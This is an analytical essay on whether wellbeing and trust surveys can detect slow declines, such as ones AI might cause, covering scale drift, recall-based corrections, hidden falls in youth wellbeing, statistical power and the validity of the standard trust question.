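Suppose latent satisfaction starts at 7 and falls by 0.03 points a year. Any of the following drifts would keep the reported average at exactly 7.

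| What moves | Yearly movement | Scale after 20 years, in first-year points |
|---|---|---|
| Both ends | Down 0.030 | −0.6 to 9.4 |
| Only the top | Down 0.043 | 0 to 9.1 |
| Only the bottom | Down 0.100 | −2.0 to 10 |

The drift in the first row would happen if only 3% of adults each year lowered both ends of their scale by one point. With the noise assumed earlier (0.130 points, autocorrelated at 0.3), a yearly survey would take about 15 years to detect a fall of 0.03 points a year. If the scale drifted down at half the speed needed to hide the fall completely, detection would take about 24 years.

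### Rescaling or adaptation

Most of the evidence that scales drift comes from a puzzle about periods when countries grew richer. In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin observed that richer people report being happier than poorer people, but that average happiness does not rise in the long run as a country gets richer. Later research found that people in richer countries also report being happier than people in poorer ones. Some economists dispute the flat trend, but this puzzle, known as the Easterlin paradox, has been central to happiness research ever since.

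Easterlin explained flat life satisfaction by adaptation. As incomes rise, people feel they need more income, and their satisfaction returns to its old level. If so, the survey is accurate, because people feel no better. Rescaling would produce the same flat series, but in that case people do feel better and grade their lives more strictly because their expectations have risen.

The same ambiguity applies to harm. In a 1978 study by Philip Brickman and colleagues, people paralysed in accidents rated their lives before the injury higher than uninjured people rated theirs. The injury may have lowered the standard by which they judged their earlier lives, or they may have remembered those lives as better than they had felt at the time.

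If people have adapted to a slow decline, no improvement to the life-evaluation question will reveal the loss, and the analyst needs evidence about the conditions themselves. If people have instead rescaled their answers, they are still dissatisfied, and a better survey could detect that.

### Comparing memories with the original answers

Prati and Senik try to measure changes in how people use the scale by asking them about the past. In 1959 Americans rated their lives at 6.58 on average. In 1964 interviewers asked people to rate their lives as of five years earlier, and the average was 5.92. Both numbers describe 1959, but people gave the second one using their 1964 scale. If they remembered correctly, the gap of 0.66 points measures how much more strictly people were rating their lives by 1964.

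People remember their past ratings imperfectly, so Prati and Senik estimated the memory error separately. They interviewed 1,647 Americans twice, two weeks apart, assuming that nobody's scale would change much in that time. In the second interview, people remembered their earlier rating as 0.12 points lower than it had been (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.17). Subtracting 0.12 from the gap leaves a shift of just over half a point between 1959 and 1964.

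They repeated this step for each five-year period up to 2004–2008, using 19 American surveys. They also applied the method to two European countries in the first year of COVID-19, when raw life evaluations barely changed, and to Ukraine before and during the Russian invasion.

| Country and period | Change in reported average | Change after correction |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1959–63 to 2004–08 | +0.52 | +6.1 (shift) or +10.6 (stretch) |
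| Germany, 2019 to 2020 | +0.08 | −0.59 |
| France, 2019 to 2020 | +0.12 | −0.11 |
| Ukraine, 2018 to 2023 | +0.01 | −2.0 (shift) or −1.4 (stretch) |

The corrected American figures roughly follow income per head, which almost tripled. But the correction assumes that nobody adapts, while the uncorrected series assumes that nobody rescales. Prati and Senik call both assumptions implausibly extreme and warn against concluding that American happiness more than doubled. They expect the truth to lie in between.

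The Ukrainian result is the most worrying for anyone relying on the ladder. Ukrainians rated their lives at 4.66 in 2018 and 4.67 in 2023, but in 2023 they remembered 2018 as 6.56. If even half of that remembered drop was real, Gallup's average did not show a large loss during a war. Part of the gap may exist because millions of people had left Ukraine by 2023, so the two samples represent slightly different populations.

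The French result is much weaker. In 2020 people gave the present and the previous year the same average score, 6.72, so the entire estimated fall comes from the memory correction. Still, 2020 was unusual, because in every other year from 2016 to 2023 French respondents rated the present at least 0.13 points above the previous year.

France also gives a rough idea of how fast a scale can move. Under the shift model, the French scale rose by 0.78 points between 2016 and 2023, or 0.11 a year. That is almost four times the speed needed to hide a fall of 0.03 a year, but in the opposite direction. If people kept raising their standards like this, a real decline would look steeper than it was. The movement was also uneven. The scale dropped by 0.25 points in 2020, equal to about eight years of the hidden drift in the example, and rose by 0.65 in 2021.

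These French figures come from a life-satisfaction question and may not apply to the ladder. *Are international happiness rankings reliable?* (2025) compares the two kinds of question in three international surveys and finds that they produce different answer distributions and country rankings.

### How far memory can be trusted

The method depends on people remembering how they felt. Easterlin thought that they remember their circumstances and work out how satisfied they must have been. If he was right, a German asked in 2022 about 2020 would remember the lockdowns and give a low number, whatever they had felt at the time. The German estimate relies entirely on such hindsight. French data suggest that hindsight changes the ratings. People reported satisfaction of 6.72 in 2020, but a year later they remembered it as 5.96. Either they had used the scale more leniently during the pandemic,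 or the year looked worse to them once it was over.

Prati and Senik also assume that the average memory error is the same over five years as over two weeks. To test this, they asked 557 people in Britain to recall their income, which isn't measured on a scale whose meaning can shift. The average error was about the same for one year ago as for two years ago. This gives the assumption some support, but the test covers a much narrower range of intervals, and people may misremember feelings differently from income. The conclusion is still fairly robust for the American series, where the memory error would have to be about 0.74 points, six times the estimate, to remove the whole upward shift of the scale.

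A larger problem is that the error may depend on how people feel now. In an abstract for a talk at the Aix-Marseille School of Economics, Prati describes comparing yearly satisfaction reports from more than 27,000 people in Britain with their own views of whether they had become more or less satisfied. Inconsistencies were widespread, and the features of the scale could not fully explain them. Happy people tended to remember more improvement than they had reported, and unhappy people tended to remember more decline. If the error does depend on current feelings, a single correction of 0.12 would be wrong for an unhappy population, and the method would exaggerate Ukraine's loss.

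Prati and Senik answer partly by showing that life events explain corrected changes in satisfaction better than reported ones. In German data from the 1980s, events such as marriage and job loss explained 1.1% of the variation in reported changes and 1.5% to 2.2% of the variation in corrected changes. In a British online panel, the figures were 2.8% and 10% to 11%. But people in the British panel listed the year's events and recalled their earlier satisfaction in the same interview. Someone who has just mentioned losing a job may infer, rather than remember, that they were more satisfied the year before, which would also tie corrected changes more closely to events.

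Decisions people make after the interview provide a fairer test. In the German data, corrected changes in satisfaction predicted marriage and childbirth in the following year better than reported changes did. The two predicted about equally well whether unemployed people would find work.

### What respondents say about their own scales

Kaiser (2022), in *Using memories to assess the intrapersonal comparability of wellbeing reports*, used simpler memories from a British panel, which asked people only whether they were more satisfied than a year ago, less satisfied or about the same. Kaiser found that events usually move people's satisfaction and the standard they grade it by in the same direction, and that unemployment and widowhood affect that standard especially strongly. Someone who loses a job would then become less satisfied but also grade more leniently, so the reported fall would understate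 the loss. Surveys could therefore understate a decline in wellbeing if AI causes it through job losses.

Fabian (2021), in *Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data*, looked for rescaling, a change in what the numbers mean to people, in two surveys of 278 and 1,050 people. He designed the surveys to make memory error an unconvincing explanation for the results. He concluded that people who would say their lives were improving might still give the same number year after year. *What Cognitive Interviews Reveal about Life Satisfaction Measurement* reports interviews in which 100 people in Britain explained how they chose their number. Many never used the top of the scale, and major shocks seemed to change what the numbers meant to people. The interviews could show that this happens, but not how much it moves a national average.

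Prati and Senik asked 1,627 Americans whether their ideas of the best and worst possible life had changed in five years. For the best possible life, 42% said their idea had risen and 20% said it had fallen. For the worst, 18% said it had risen and 32% said it had fallen. Since 30% reported no change at either end, most respondents think their scale has moved. More of them raised the top of the scale than lowered it, which on its own would make a decline in wellbeing look worse. Changes at the top could hide a decline only if more people lowered it than raised it, as may have happened in France in 2020.

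### The case that scales are stable enough

Researchers can test whether the scale has stretched by comparing the effects of life events over time, which doesn't rely on people's memories. If losing a job causes as much unhappiness now as it did 30 years ago, but each point on the scale now represents a larger difference in happiness, job loss should lower the reported score by fewer points. Harrison (2025), in *Scaling the Easterlin Paradox*, measured the effects of five events using about 650,000 observations from Germany between 1991 and 2022.

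The average effect shrank by about 35%. If stretching of the scale explained all of this, the scale would now be about 54% longer (1 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 1.54), and a recent average of 7.4 would be about 11 on the scale of the early 1990s. But a general stretch should have weakened the effects of all five events. The effects of unemployment and of moving in with a partner became clearly weaker, and the effect of a new relationship somewhat weaker, while separation and the death of a partner lowered satisfaction about as much as before. Harrison's estimates for the last two are too imprecise to rule out some weakening.

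Unemployment may also have become easier to bear, in which case the scale need not have changed. Harrison considers this less likely but cannot rule it out. Rising living standards are the usual explanation for a longer scale, but the effects still declined when they were allowed to vary with income. The test also can't detect a shift in the scale, because a shift moves everyone's score equally and leaves the differences between scores unchanged. This is a serious limitation here because a downward shift in the scale is the simplest way for a decline in wellbeing to be hidden. The Wellbeing Research Centre's *A changing wellbeing scale?* (2026) reports that Harrison and Prati have since proposed a new correction, the V-LINE.

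Researchers could similarly test whether reported satisfaction still predicts decisions such as divorce, but the result would be hard to interpret. Suppose each point of underlying satisfaction lowers the chance of divorce by one percentage point. If the scale stretches so that each reported point covers two underlying points, the link between reported satisfaction and divorce will become stronger. If satisfaction affects divorce mainly near the bottom of the scale, the same stretching could weaken the link. A constant link is therefore only weak evidence that the scale has stayed constant.

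Many researchers think the problem is small. According to the Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales*, psychologists generally see no difficulty in comparing answers. The institute's *Comparability linearity and neutrality pilot report* notes that the philosopher Michael Plant reviewed the limited evidence in 2020 and tentatively concluded that the scales are comparable and evenly spaced. Harrison's own review mentions memory studies in which only about 10% of respondents seemed to rescale. It also cites a 2006 comparison by Daniel Kahneman and Alan Krueger, who found that life circumstances had similar effects on life satisfaction and on daily mood. Rescaling should distort only life satisfaction, so they saw little sign of it.

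However, rescaling by even 10% of people could hide a slow decline. If each of them lowered both ends of their scale by three points over a decade, the average would drift by 0.03 points a year, which may be too small to matter for most research on happiness.

### When the steps are unequal

Averages can mislead even if everyone keeps using the scale the same way. Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang argued in 2019 that answers on a happiness scale show only the order of the levels. An 8 is better than a 7, but the step from 7 to 8 may not be as large as the step from 6 to 7, and spacing the steps differently can change which of two averages is higher.

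Suppose half the population answers 6 and half answers 8 in the first year, for an average of 7.0. In the second year, 10% answer 6 and 90% answer 7, for an average of 6.9, an apparent fall of 0.1. But if the step from 7 to 8 is worth only half as much as the step from 6 to 7, an 8 counts as 7.5. The averages then become 6.75 and 6.9, so average wellbeing has risen by 0.15.

This reversal is possible because some people moved up while others moved down. If the share of people at or below every step had grown, no spacing of the steps could turn the fall into a rise, as long as everyone on a step was equally satisfied. Bond and Lang do not accept that condition, because people who all answer 7 may differ in how satisfied they are. Their objection is hard to refute completely, but there is evidence that the spacing is roughly even. When people rate their own height on a subjective scale, their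 scores rise roughly linearly with their real height. But in the interviews in *What Cognitive Interviews Reveal about Life Satisfaction Measurement*, respondents rarely described their own use of the scale as linear. Publishing the share of answers on each step would at least show whether a change in the average depends on the spacing.

### Questions that would reveal a drifting scale

The cheapest addition is a recall question. Prati and Senik recommend asking about present satisfaction and then immediately about satisfaction a year ago, at the same time every year. At least once, the survey should also ask about satisfaction two weeks ago, to measure the memory error in that country. In 2009, Gallup dropped the World Poll question that asked about people's lives five years earlier, and it brought the question back in 2023.

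A recall question needs a large sample to detect a slow drift. Suppose Gallup asks 1,000 people in 2028 where they stood in 2023 and compares their answers with the ratings given in 2023. If the sampling error of each average is 0.082 points, as assumed earlier, and memory errors are like those of Americans, the standard error of the comparison is about 0.12. A drift of 0.03 points a year would move the scale by only 0.15 points over the five years, so the survey would have about a one-in-four chance of detecting it. With 10,000 interviews on each date, the chance would be about 90%.

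Yearly recall adds another difficulty, because the analyst has to subtract the memory error once for every year. The current estimate of that error is uncertain by about 0.055 points in either direction, almost twice the yearly decline in the example. Reducing the uncertainty to 0.01 points would require interviewing about 50,000 people twice.

Vignettes, which do not rely on memory, are short descriptions of an invented person's life that respondents rate on the same scale as their own. If the average rating of an unchanged vignette rises year after year, people have probably become more lenient. Ten yearly surveys of 1,000 people each would probably detect a rise of 0.03 points a year, if the ratings are as spread out as ladder answers and no random shifts affect a whole year's ratings. The method assumes that people judge the invented life by the standard they use for their own, and that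 their own troubles do not change how they imagine it. Few large surveys include vignettes because they take up expensive interview time. Some researchers instead ask people to rate the brightness of a light or the colour of a shape, which can show a general habit of choosing high numbers but not a change in what people think a good life is.

Panels let researchers compare each person's memory with their earlier answer. The German Socio-Economic Panel (SOEP) included questions for this purpose in 2022, and SOEP's *Evaluating the comparability of life satisfaction responses* lists a constant scale over time among the things it tests. A panel that follows only its original members would miss a drift between generations. If 2% of adults died each year and were replaced by young people whose scale was 1.5 points lower, the national scale would drift by 0.03 points a year without anyone changing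 their standards. Vignettes given to a new sample each year could also detect this drift.

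## Declines among the young hidden in a stable average

People under 25 in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand rate their lives much lower than people of that age did in the late 2000s. Helliwell and colleagues put the average fall at 0.86 points on the ladder between 2006–2010 and 2023–2025. The falls were 0.62 in Australia, 0.72 in New Zealand, 0.96 in the United States and 1.14 in Canada. Ratings also fell among people born between 1981 and 1996, but changed little among those born in 1980 or earlier.

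Young people in most other countries have done better. In 85 of 136 countries, under-25s rated their lives higher in 2023–2025 than in 2006–2010. Between 2006–2011 and 2020–2025, under-25s' ratings rose by 0.26 points in Latin America and fell by 0.31 in Western Europe. Gallup surveyed Western Europe and the four English-speaking countries by telephone throughout, so its 2020 change of method did not cause the falls there.

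### How a fall of 0.86 points becomes 0.13

If under-25s are 15% of the sample (an assumed share) and everyone else's rating stays the same, the national average falls by 0.15 × 0.86, or 0.13 points. Comparing two three-year pools can reliably detect a fall of 0.19 points or more, but would miss a fall of 0.13 about half the time.

Gains among other people can completely cancel the fall among the young in a national average. *The generational happiness switch in Norway* describes a steady decline in young people's wellbeing since the mid-2010s, while people over 60 have become the happiest Norwegians. On Gallup's ladder, Norwegian under-25s lost 0.67 points, but Norway still ranks sixth in the world. Assuming that 15% of Norwegian adults are under 25 and 30% are over 60, a gain of a third of a point among the older group would leave the average unchanged.

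A national average can also hide improvements. People in the former East Germany rated their lives 0.46 points below other Germans in 2008–2010, and by 2023–2025 the gap had closed. Helliwell and colleagues calculate that this large change added only 0.08 points to the German average, because only about a fifth of Germans live in the east.

A decline that stays with a generation as it ages would eventually show in the national average. Suppose today's under-25s still rate their lives 0.86 points lower in ten years, and the people who replace them start equally low. About 30% of adults would then be affected, and the national average would be 0.26 points lower, a large enough drop to detect by comparing two three-year pools of survey data. If people instead recover as they leave their twenties, the average would stay only 0.13 points lower, however many generations went through the same decline.

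### What the group's own data can detect

Looking at the young separately removes the dilution but leaves far fewer interviews. If the survey interviews 150 under-25s a year, with the same standard deviation and design effect as before, the standard error is 2.2 × √(1.4 ÷ 150), or 0.21 points. The minimum detectable effect between two single years is then 0.84 points, almost as large as the actual fall. Pooling three years on each side of the comparison lowers it to 0.49 points.

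| Group and interviews per year | Between single years | Between three-year pools |
|---|---|---|
| All adults, 1,000 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Under-25s, 150 | 0.84 | 0.49 |
| Under-25s, 85 | 1.12 | 0.65 |
| Under-25s in four countries, 150 in each | 0.42 | 0.24 |

*Minimum detectable effect in ladder points, with 80% power. Assumed: SD 2.2, design effect 1.4, sampling error only.*

Gallup's actual samples of young people are smaller than 150. It interviewed 2,216 under-25s in the four countries in 2006–2011 and 1,968 in 2020–2025, or roughly 80 to 95 per country per year. Weighting gives young people their proper share of the national average but doesn't increase the number interviewed.

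Young people in these countries also give more similar answers than the calculation assumes. The standard errors published by Helliwell and colleagues imply that the SD multiplied by the square root of the design effect is about 1.9, not the assumed 2.6. With this smaller value, 85 interviews a year give thresholds of 0.82 and 0.47 points, very close to those for 150 interviews in the table.

An analyst who pools several years of a single country's data can detect a fall of 0.86 points. But comparing two three-year pools, each with 150 young respondents a year, would detect a fall of 0.31 points, the average in Western Europe, only about 43% of the time.

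Extra interviews help more for young people than for the whole population, because sampling error is the main source of noise in a small group. With year-level noise of 0.10 points, quadrupling the number of young respondents would shorten the time needed to detect a steady decline by about 27%, compared with 11% for the national average.

### How long the decline went unnoticed

In American school surveys, the decline began in about 2012. Twenge (2019) reports in *The Sad State of Happiness in the United States* that happiness and life satisfaction rose from 1991 to 2011 and then suddenly fell in Monitoring the Future, a yearly survey of pupils aged 13 to 18. Some clinical measures may have begun to worsen earlier. *A Global Decline in Adolescents' Subjective Well-Being* cites American studies in which depression, self-injury and suicide among adolescents began to rise between 2005 and 2008.

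The CDC's much larger telephone survey of more than 400,000 adults a year shows the mental health of the young diverging from everyone else's after 2014. *The declining mental health of the young* (Blanchflower, Bryson and Xu, 2025) counts people as in despair if they say their mental health was "not good" on all of the past 30 days.

| In despair | 2009 | 2014 | 2018 | 2022 | 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
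| All adults | 5.1% | 5.6% | 6.2% | 7.0% | 6.6% |
| Women under 25 | 5.6% | 5.2% | 8.9% | 10.8% | 9.3% |
| Men under 25 | 3.0% | 3.9% | 5.3% | 7.3% | 6.6% |

Between 2014 and 2018 the rate rose by about 70% among young women but by only 10% among all adults. In a British panel, Blanchflower and colleagues found that despair among young women, measured differently, rose from 4.4% in 2009 to 12.7% in 2021, with most of the increase after 2016.

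Researchers were still reporting rising happiness among young people after the decline had begun. In November 2015, Medical Xpress' *Adults' happiness on the decline, research found* (2015) described American teenagers and young adults as "happier than ever". The article covered *More Happiness for Young People and Less for Mature Adults* (Twenge, Sherman and Lyubomirsky, 2016), which used surveys of 1.3 million people from 1972 to 2014. Its data included the first two years of the fall in the school survey, but two years of decline have little effect on a comparison that covers four decades.

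The earliest national study of rising depression that Twenge cites appeared in 2016, and her paper on the fall in pupils' happiness followed in 2018, about six years after the fall began. In 2022, *National Data on Age Gradients in Well-being Among US Adults* found that wellbeing now rose with age, whereas American data from the early 2000s had shown a low point in midlife. This suggested that wellbeing had fallen among the young, although a single survey cannot show whether they will become happier as they age.

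The World Happiness Report took longer to make the decline prominent. Its 2015 edition had a chapter on age, which found the youngest group happiest in every region. The 2019 edition included Twenge's chapter on the United States, but the report first ranked countries separately by age in 2024. That year the United States dropped out of the top 20 for the first time. The Wellbeing Research Centre's *World Happiness Report 2024* (2024) attributed this to a large fall in happiness among people under 30. Helliwell, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Happiness of the younger, the older, and those in between*, explained that they had only just reached enough survey years to start separating the effects of age from those of history.

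To estimate how much of that 12-year delay was unavoidable, suppose under-25s' ladder scores fell steadily by 0.86 points from 2012 to 2024, with 150 young respondents per country each year and independent year-level noise of 0.10 points. Using t values and only the surveys taken during the decline, an analyst would need 25 yearly surveys to detect it in one country's national average, which would take until 2036 if the decline continued at the same rate. The analyst would need 11 surveys, ending in 2022, to detect it in the average for that country's under-25s, and eight, ending in 2019, in an average for under-25s across the four countries.

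Young people's ladder scores may have started falling later than their scores in the school surveys. Helliwell and colleagues group their data on generations into periods of several years, and the youngest generation's sharp decline appears from 2016 onwards. If the whole fall happened between 2016 and 2024, it was steeper, and it would have been detectable in the four-country average after six surveys, in 2021. Whether the fall began in 2016 or earlier, Gallup had enough data for a warning some years before 2024, but an analyst would have had to look at the young separately and combine the right countries.

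Large school surveys can detect a decline sooner. In the Netherlands, pupils' average life satisfaction fell from 7.83 in 2009 to 7.68 in 2013, and *Trends over Time in Adolescent Emotional Wellbeing in the Netherlands, 2005-2017* reports that this drop of 0.15 points was statistically significant. Each survey had more than 5,000 pupils. Gallup could not have detected such a small change in a sample of 150 young people.

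The fall is now well established, though researchers still dispute whether social media caused it. In *Declining Life Satisfaction and Happiness Among Young Adults in Six English-speaking Countries*, Twenge and Blanchflower (2025) found it in several independent surveys, so Gallup's small samples are not the only evidence. But they noted that very little recent research had tracked adults' life satisfaction year by year, especially among the young.

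### Choosing groups before looking at the results

The under-25s in four particular countries are an obvious group to watch only in hindsight. In 2012 an analyst could equally have picked pensioners, single parents or farmers. If an analyst runs independent tests on ten unchanged groups at the 5% level, there is a 40% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant change.

The Bonferroni correction applies to subgroups as well as countries. Testing ten groups the size of the under-25s raises the minimum detectable effect between three-year pools from 0.49 to 0.63 points. Testing ten such groups in each of 136 countries requires a correction for 1,360 tests, which raises the minimum to 0.86 points. A decline the size of the one in the four English-speaking countries would then be only just large enough to detect reliably in any one country.

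A short list of groups, written before the data arrive, is therefore much more sensitive than a wide search. It should include people of different ages, since an average rating can hide unhappy young people just as an overall death rate can hide rising deaths in midlife. It should also fix the age limits of each group. Helliwell and colleagues use under-25s, while *Life Ratings of Young Adults Down 20 Points Since 2010* (Witters, 2026) reports that the share of Americans under 30 whom Gallup classes as thriving is 20 percentage points below its 2010 high. Both choices are reasonable, but an analyst who tries several age limits and starting years has many more chances of finding a striking result.

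The same discipline applies to choosing which countries to pool. The World Happiness Report has regularly used the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand as one of its ten regions, so nobody chose the group to produce this finding. In the four countries combined, the fall from 2006–2011 to 2020–2025 was 0.81 points, with a standard error of 0.06. Pooling too many countries would have hidden the fall again. *Cross-National Time Trends in Adolescent Mental Well-Being From 2002 to 2018* combined surveys of 915,054 adolescents in 36 countries and found no overall change in life satisfaction, although wellbeing had declined in the richer countries.

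Analysts can also test whether the gap between young and older people has changed. This cancels out any shock, change of method or drift in the scale that affects both groups equally. With 150 younger and 850 older respondents, the minimum detectable effect between single years rises only from 0.84 points for the young alone to 0.91 points for the gap.

A result that loses statistical significance in a subgroup may still hold there. In a survey of 17 Latin American countries, Helliwell and colleagues compared how strongly use of two kinds of social media platform was associated with life satisfaction. The difference was 0.040 among all women and 0.037 among young women. But the p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the true difference were zero, rose from 0.002 to 0.19 because the young women were a much smaller group.

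### People whom the samples cannot isolate

The people whom AI affects first may be a much smaller group than the under-25s. Suppose 2% of adults are in the first few years of an office job that AI can largely do. A survey of 1,000 people would include about 20 of them, and it could reliably detect a fall in their average rating only if the fall was at least 2.3 points between single years, or 1.3 points between three-year pools. Averaging over 20 countries would lower the threshold for three-year pools to 0.30 points, but only if pollsters recorded occupation and experience the same way in every country. Translators, illustrators and people who depend on a chatbot for company may be even smaller groups.

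Asking people whether they use AI would not help for long. When Gallup asked in 2022 whether people had used any social media in the past 30 days, 96% of under-25s in the four English-speaking countries said yes. Those answers did not distinguish light users from heavy ones, so Helliwell and colleagues turned to other surveys that had asked about hours and platforms. Questions about AI would also need to cover how much people use it and what for.

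One of those other surveys was PISA, the OECD's international assessment of 15-year-olds. According to the OECD's *PISA 2025 Results Volume I*, more than 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies took part in 2025. That is an average of over 8,000 per country or economy, enough to compare quite narrow groups. But in 2022 PISA had no life-satisfaction data for the United States, Canada, Australia or New Zealand, as the World Happiness Report acknowledges, so it could not help explain the largest declines.

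Wellbeing surveys leave out younger children almost entirely. Gallup interviews nobody under 15, and IISD's *World Happiness Report 2024 Assesses Happiness Across Generations* notes that data on the wellbeing of children below that age are limited. An eight-year-old who talked to a chatbot every day in 2026 could not enter Gallup's sample until 2033.

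## What the standard trust question measures

Young Americans also trust other people less than older Americans do. In *Americans' Trust in One Another* (Silver, Keeter and colleagues, 2025), 26% of adults under 30 say most people can be trusted, compared with 44% of those aged 65 and over. These figures come from the standard question, which has two answers, "most people can be trusted" and "you can't be too careful". It does not specify who "most people" are or what one might trust them to do. AI could damage a narrower kind of trust, such as trust in strangers online, without changing many answers.

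### Half a century of answers

In the General Social Survey, the share of Americans who said most people can be trusted fell from 46% in 1972 to 34% in 2018, an average of 0.26 points a year. Under the assumptions used earlier, including year-level noise of 1.5 points, a survey run every two years would take 22 years to detect a decline that slow.

The trend since 2018 is less clear. Well-Being in America's *The Long Retreat of Trust*, an anonymous analysis of the survey's data, puts the share at 26% in 2022 and 25% in 2024, the lowest in the series. But Pew asked 36,908 people in 2023–24 and got 34%, the same as the 2018 figure. Silver and colleagues conclude that the decline has largely stopped.

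The change of survey mode and the "it depends" option could explain much of this gap. NORC also asks some General Social Survey respondents a version of the question, *trustnv*, in which only people interviewed by telephone can volunteer "it depends". Before weighting, 33% of those who answered it in 2022 and 34% in 2024 gave the trusting answer, close to Pew's figure. Only about 600 people answered it in each year, so a fall of five points between the two surveys remains possible. Pew's figure may also be too high, because only 20% of the people it contacted responded, and trusting people may have been more willing to respond. Still, a fall of nine points since 2018 looks unlikely.

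### What a two-way answer hides

A person can agree with both answers, believing that most people are trustworthy but staying careful because one dishonest person can do a lot of harm. In February 2025, when Pew Research Center used "most people cannot be trusted" as the second answer instead, 55% chose the trusting answer. Roughly one American in five therefore seems to be cautious without thinking badly of most people.

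Other wordings give different levels and slightly different trends. About 60% of Americans told Pew in both 2018 and 2025 that they trust most people a great deal or a fair amount. In a Marquette University poll described by the Badger Institute, 51% trusted others in November 2025, down four points from 2021. Verasight's *Nearly four in ten don't think most people can be trusted* reports that a quarter of respondents chose a middle option when offered one in 2024.

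A scale records more information than a two-way answer. In the 2024 General Social Survey, NORC asked the question on a scale from 0 (can't be too careful) to 10 (most people can be trusted), recorded as *trppl*. In the unweighted counts, the 1,535 respondents averaged about 4.1, with 22% choosing the midpoint and 18% choosing 0.

Suppose that by the next survey half of the people above 0 have moved down one step. With the same number of answers and a design effect of 1.5, comparing the two averages would have a better than 90% chance of detecting the change. If NORC recorded only whether each person was above 5, the chance would be just over 70%. A two-way question can also easily miss distrustful people becoming more distrustful. If only the people at steps 1 to 4 moved, each dropping one step, the average would fall by 0.3 points but the share above 5 would stay the same.

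People could still come to interpret the scale differently over time, as may happen with life-evaluation scales. NORC has also asked this version only once, so there is no trend yet.

### Whom people have in mind

In *Measuring Trust*, Glaeser, Laibson and colleagues (2000) tested whether people who say they trust others act that way when money is at stake. They surveyed Harvard undergraduates and had them play a game in pairs a few weeks later. One student could send up to $15 to the other, the researchers doubled it, and the recipient decided how much to give back. The researchers used the amount sent to measure trust and the share returned to measure trustworthiness.

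Answers to the standard question did not significantly predict how much students sent. Answers to two questions about strangers did, and so did students' habits of lending things and leaving doors unlocked. But an index of the standard question and two related ones, on whether people are fair and helpful, had a correlation of 0.34 with how much students gave back. Glaeser and colleagues suggest that people judge others by themselves, so honest people assume others are honest too.

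If the same is true of whole populations, a fall in measured trust might mean that people have become less honest rather than more suspicious. Conversely, AI-generated scams might make honest people far warier of strangers without changing their answers much. But the experiment is limited evidence for such a broad conclusion. With 92 pairs of students, it could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.29 or more, and Glaeser and colleagues accept that they may have missed a weak link between answers to the question and trusting behaviour.

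Many respondents aren't thinking of strangers when they answer the standard trust question. Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Assessing the validity of generalized trust questions*, asked people who had come to mind when they answered. They mentioned people they knew personally in 42% of replies and people they didn't know in only 22%. Respondents who had thought of people they knew reported much more trust.

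*How Valid Are Trust Survey Measures?* (Landesvatter and Bauer, 2024) repeated the exercise, asking 1,500 Americans from an online panel who came to mind when they answered the trust question. When the question was about "most people", 31% thought of someone they knew. Asking about "people you meet for the first time" made almost no difference, but asking about "a total stranger" cut the share to 13%.

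This makes the question less sensitive to a decline in trust. If 31% of respondents answer about acquaintances, a ten-point fall in trust in strangers would lower measured trust by only about seven points. If 42% do, as Sturgis and Smith found, it would fall by about six.

A country's answers could also change because people started thinking of a different group, but that risk seems smaller. In Landesvatter and Bauer's data, thinking of acquaintances raised trust by 0.064 on a scale from 0 to 1, so if one respondent in ten switched from acquaintances to strangers, the average would fall by less than 0.01.

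This problem affects comparisons between countries more. Delhey, Newton and Welzel (2011), in *How General Is Trust in "Most People"?*, compared answers to the standard question with answers about particular groups in 51 countries. In 41 of them, "most people" mainly meant people outside the respondent's own circle, which supports the usual reading. Respondents had a wider range of people in mind in rich countries and a much narrower one in Confucian countries, and adjusting for this difference changed some countries' ranks dramatically.

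### Lost wallets

The best defence of the question comes from an experiment with lost wallets. In *What Do Cross-Country Surveys Tell Us about Social Capital?*, Tannenbaum, Cohn and colleagues describe how researchers handed 17,303 wallets to staff at banks, hotels, museums, post offices and public offices in 40 countries. Each time, the researcher claimed to have found the wallet outside, then left. The wallets contained business cards, and the team recorded whether anyone emailed the supposed owner within 100 days.

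Staff reported more wallets in countries where more people say that most people can be trusted. This is impressive for such a vague question, especially since a similar question about whether people "have only the best intentions" did not predict the results. Trust was also higher in countries with good government, more wealth and more equal incomes (Delhey and Newton, 2004).

This evidence shows that the question can distinguish Norway from Peru, but not that it can detect a change in Norway between 2025 and 2035. Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled surveys going back to 1981 because countries' answers change so little. That stability makes the rankings credible, but it may also mean that answers are slow to reflect a new problem. Still, Silver and colleagues cite rises of around ten points or more over two decades in Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom.

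Differences between countries in how much people trust each other can reflect real differences in trustworthiness, even when people badly misjudge how trustworthy others are. *Caring and sharing* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2025) used a 2019 poll that asked people how likely they were to get a lost wallet back from a neighbour, a stranger or a police officer. People returned more wallets in countries where expectations were higher. But actual return rates were around twice as high as people expected (Wellbeing Research Centre, 2025). In Canada, the public expected one wallet in five to come back, and more than four in five did (Cyprus Mail, 2025).

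Some of that gap may come from who found the wallets. As Scientific American points out, the 40-country experiment tested staff at a desk, and a passer-by in the street might behave differently. But the public and professional economists also failed to predict that staff would be more likely to report a wallet with money in it (51%) than one without (40%), according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019).

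If people's beliefs about how others behave can be this inaccurate, they can also change while behaviour stays the same. A survey could record a collapse in trust among people who were as honest as ever, and only repeated experiments would show that the suspicion was mistaken.

### What AI could change without changing the answer

Trust in institutions is separate from trust in other people, and it can change much faster. According to Pew Research Center (2025), the share of Americans who trusted the federal government fell from 77% in 1964 to 36% in 1974, whereas trust in other people took 46 years to fall by 12 points. In 2025, trust in the federal government was 17% (Washington Examiner's *Public trust in the government at one of its lowest points* (2026)). Just the Social Facts' *Long term, short term* (2025) compares polls from 1967 and 2024 and finds that average confidence also fell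 in every institution except organized labour.

Trust in other people and trust in institutions are related. Among Americans who say most people can be trusted, 22% trust the federal government most of the time, compared with 11% of the rest. But Silver and colleagues note that researchers do not agree on which kind of trust affects the other, so a loss of confidence in courts or newspapers that relied on AI might take years to show up in answers to the standard question, or might never show up.

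Trust in documents and images could fall unnoticed in the same way, because someone who no longer believes a video or a voice message may still trust the people they meet. Similarly, suspecting that half the accounts on a dating site are automated gives a person no reason to trust most people less. But in a 2019 Pew survey, before AI image generators came into general use, 54% of Americans already thought that made-up news had a big impact on people's confidence in each other.

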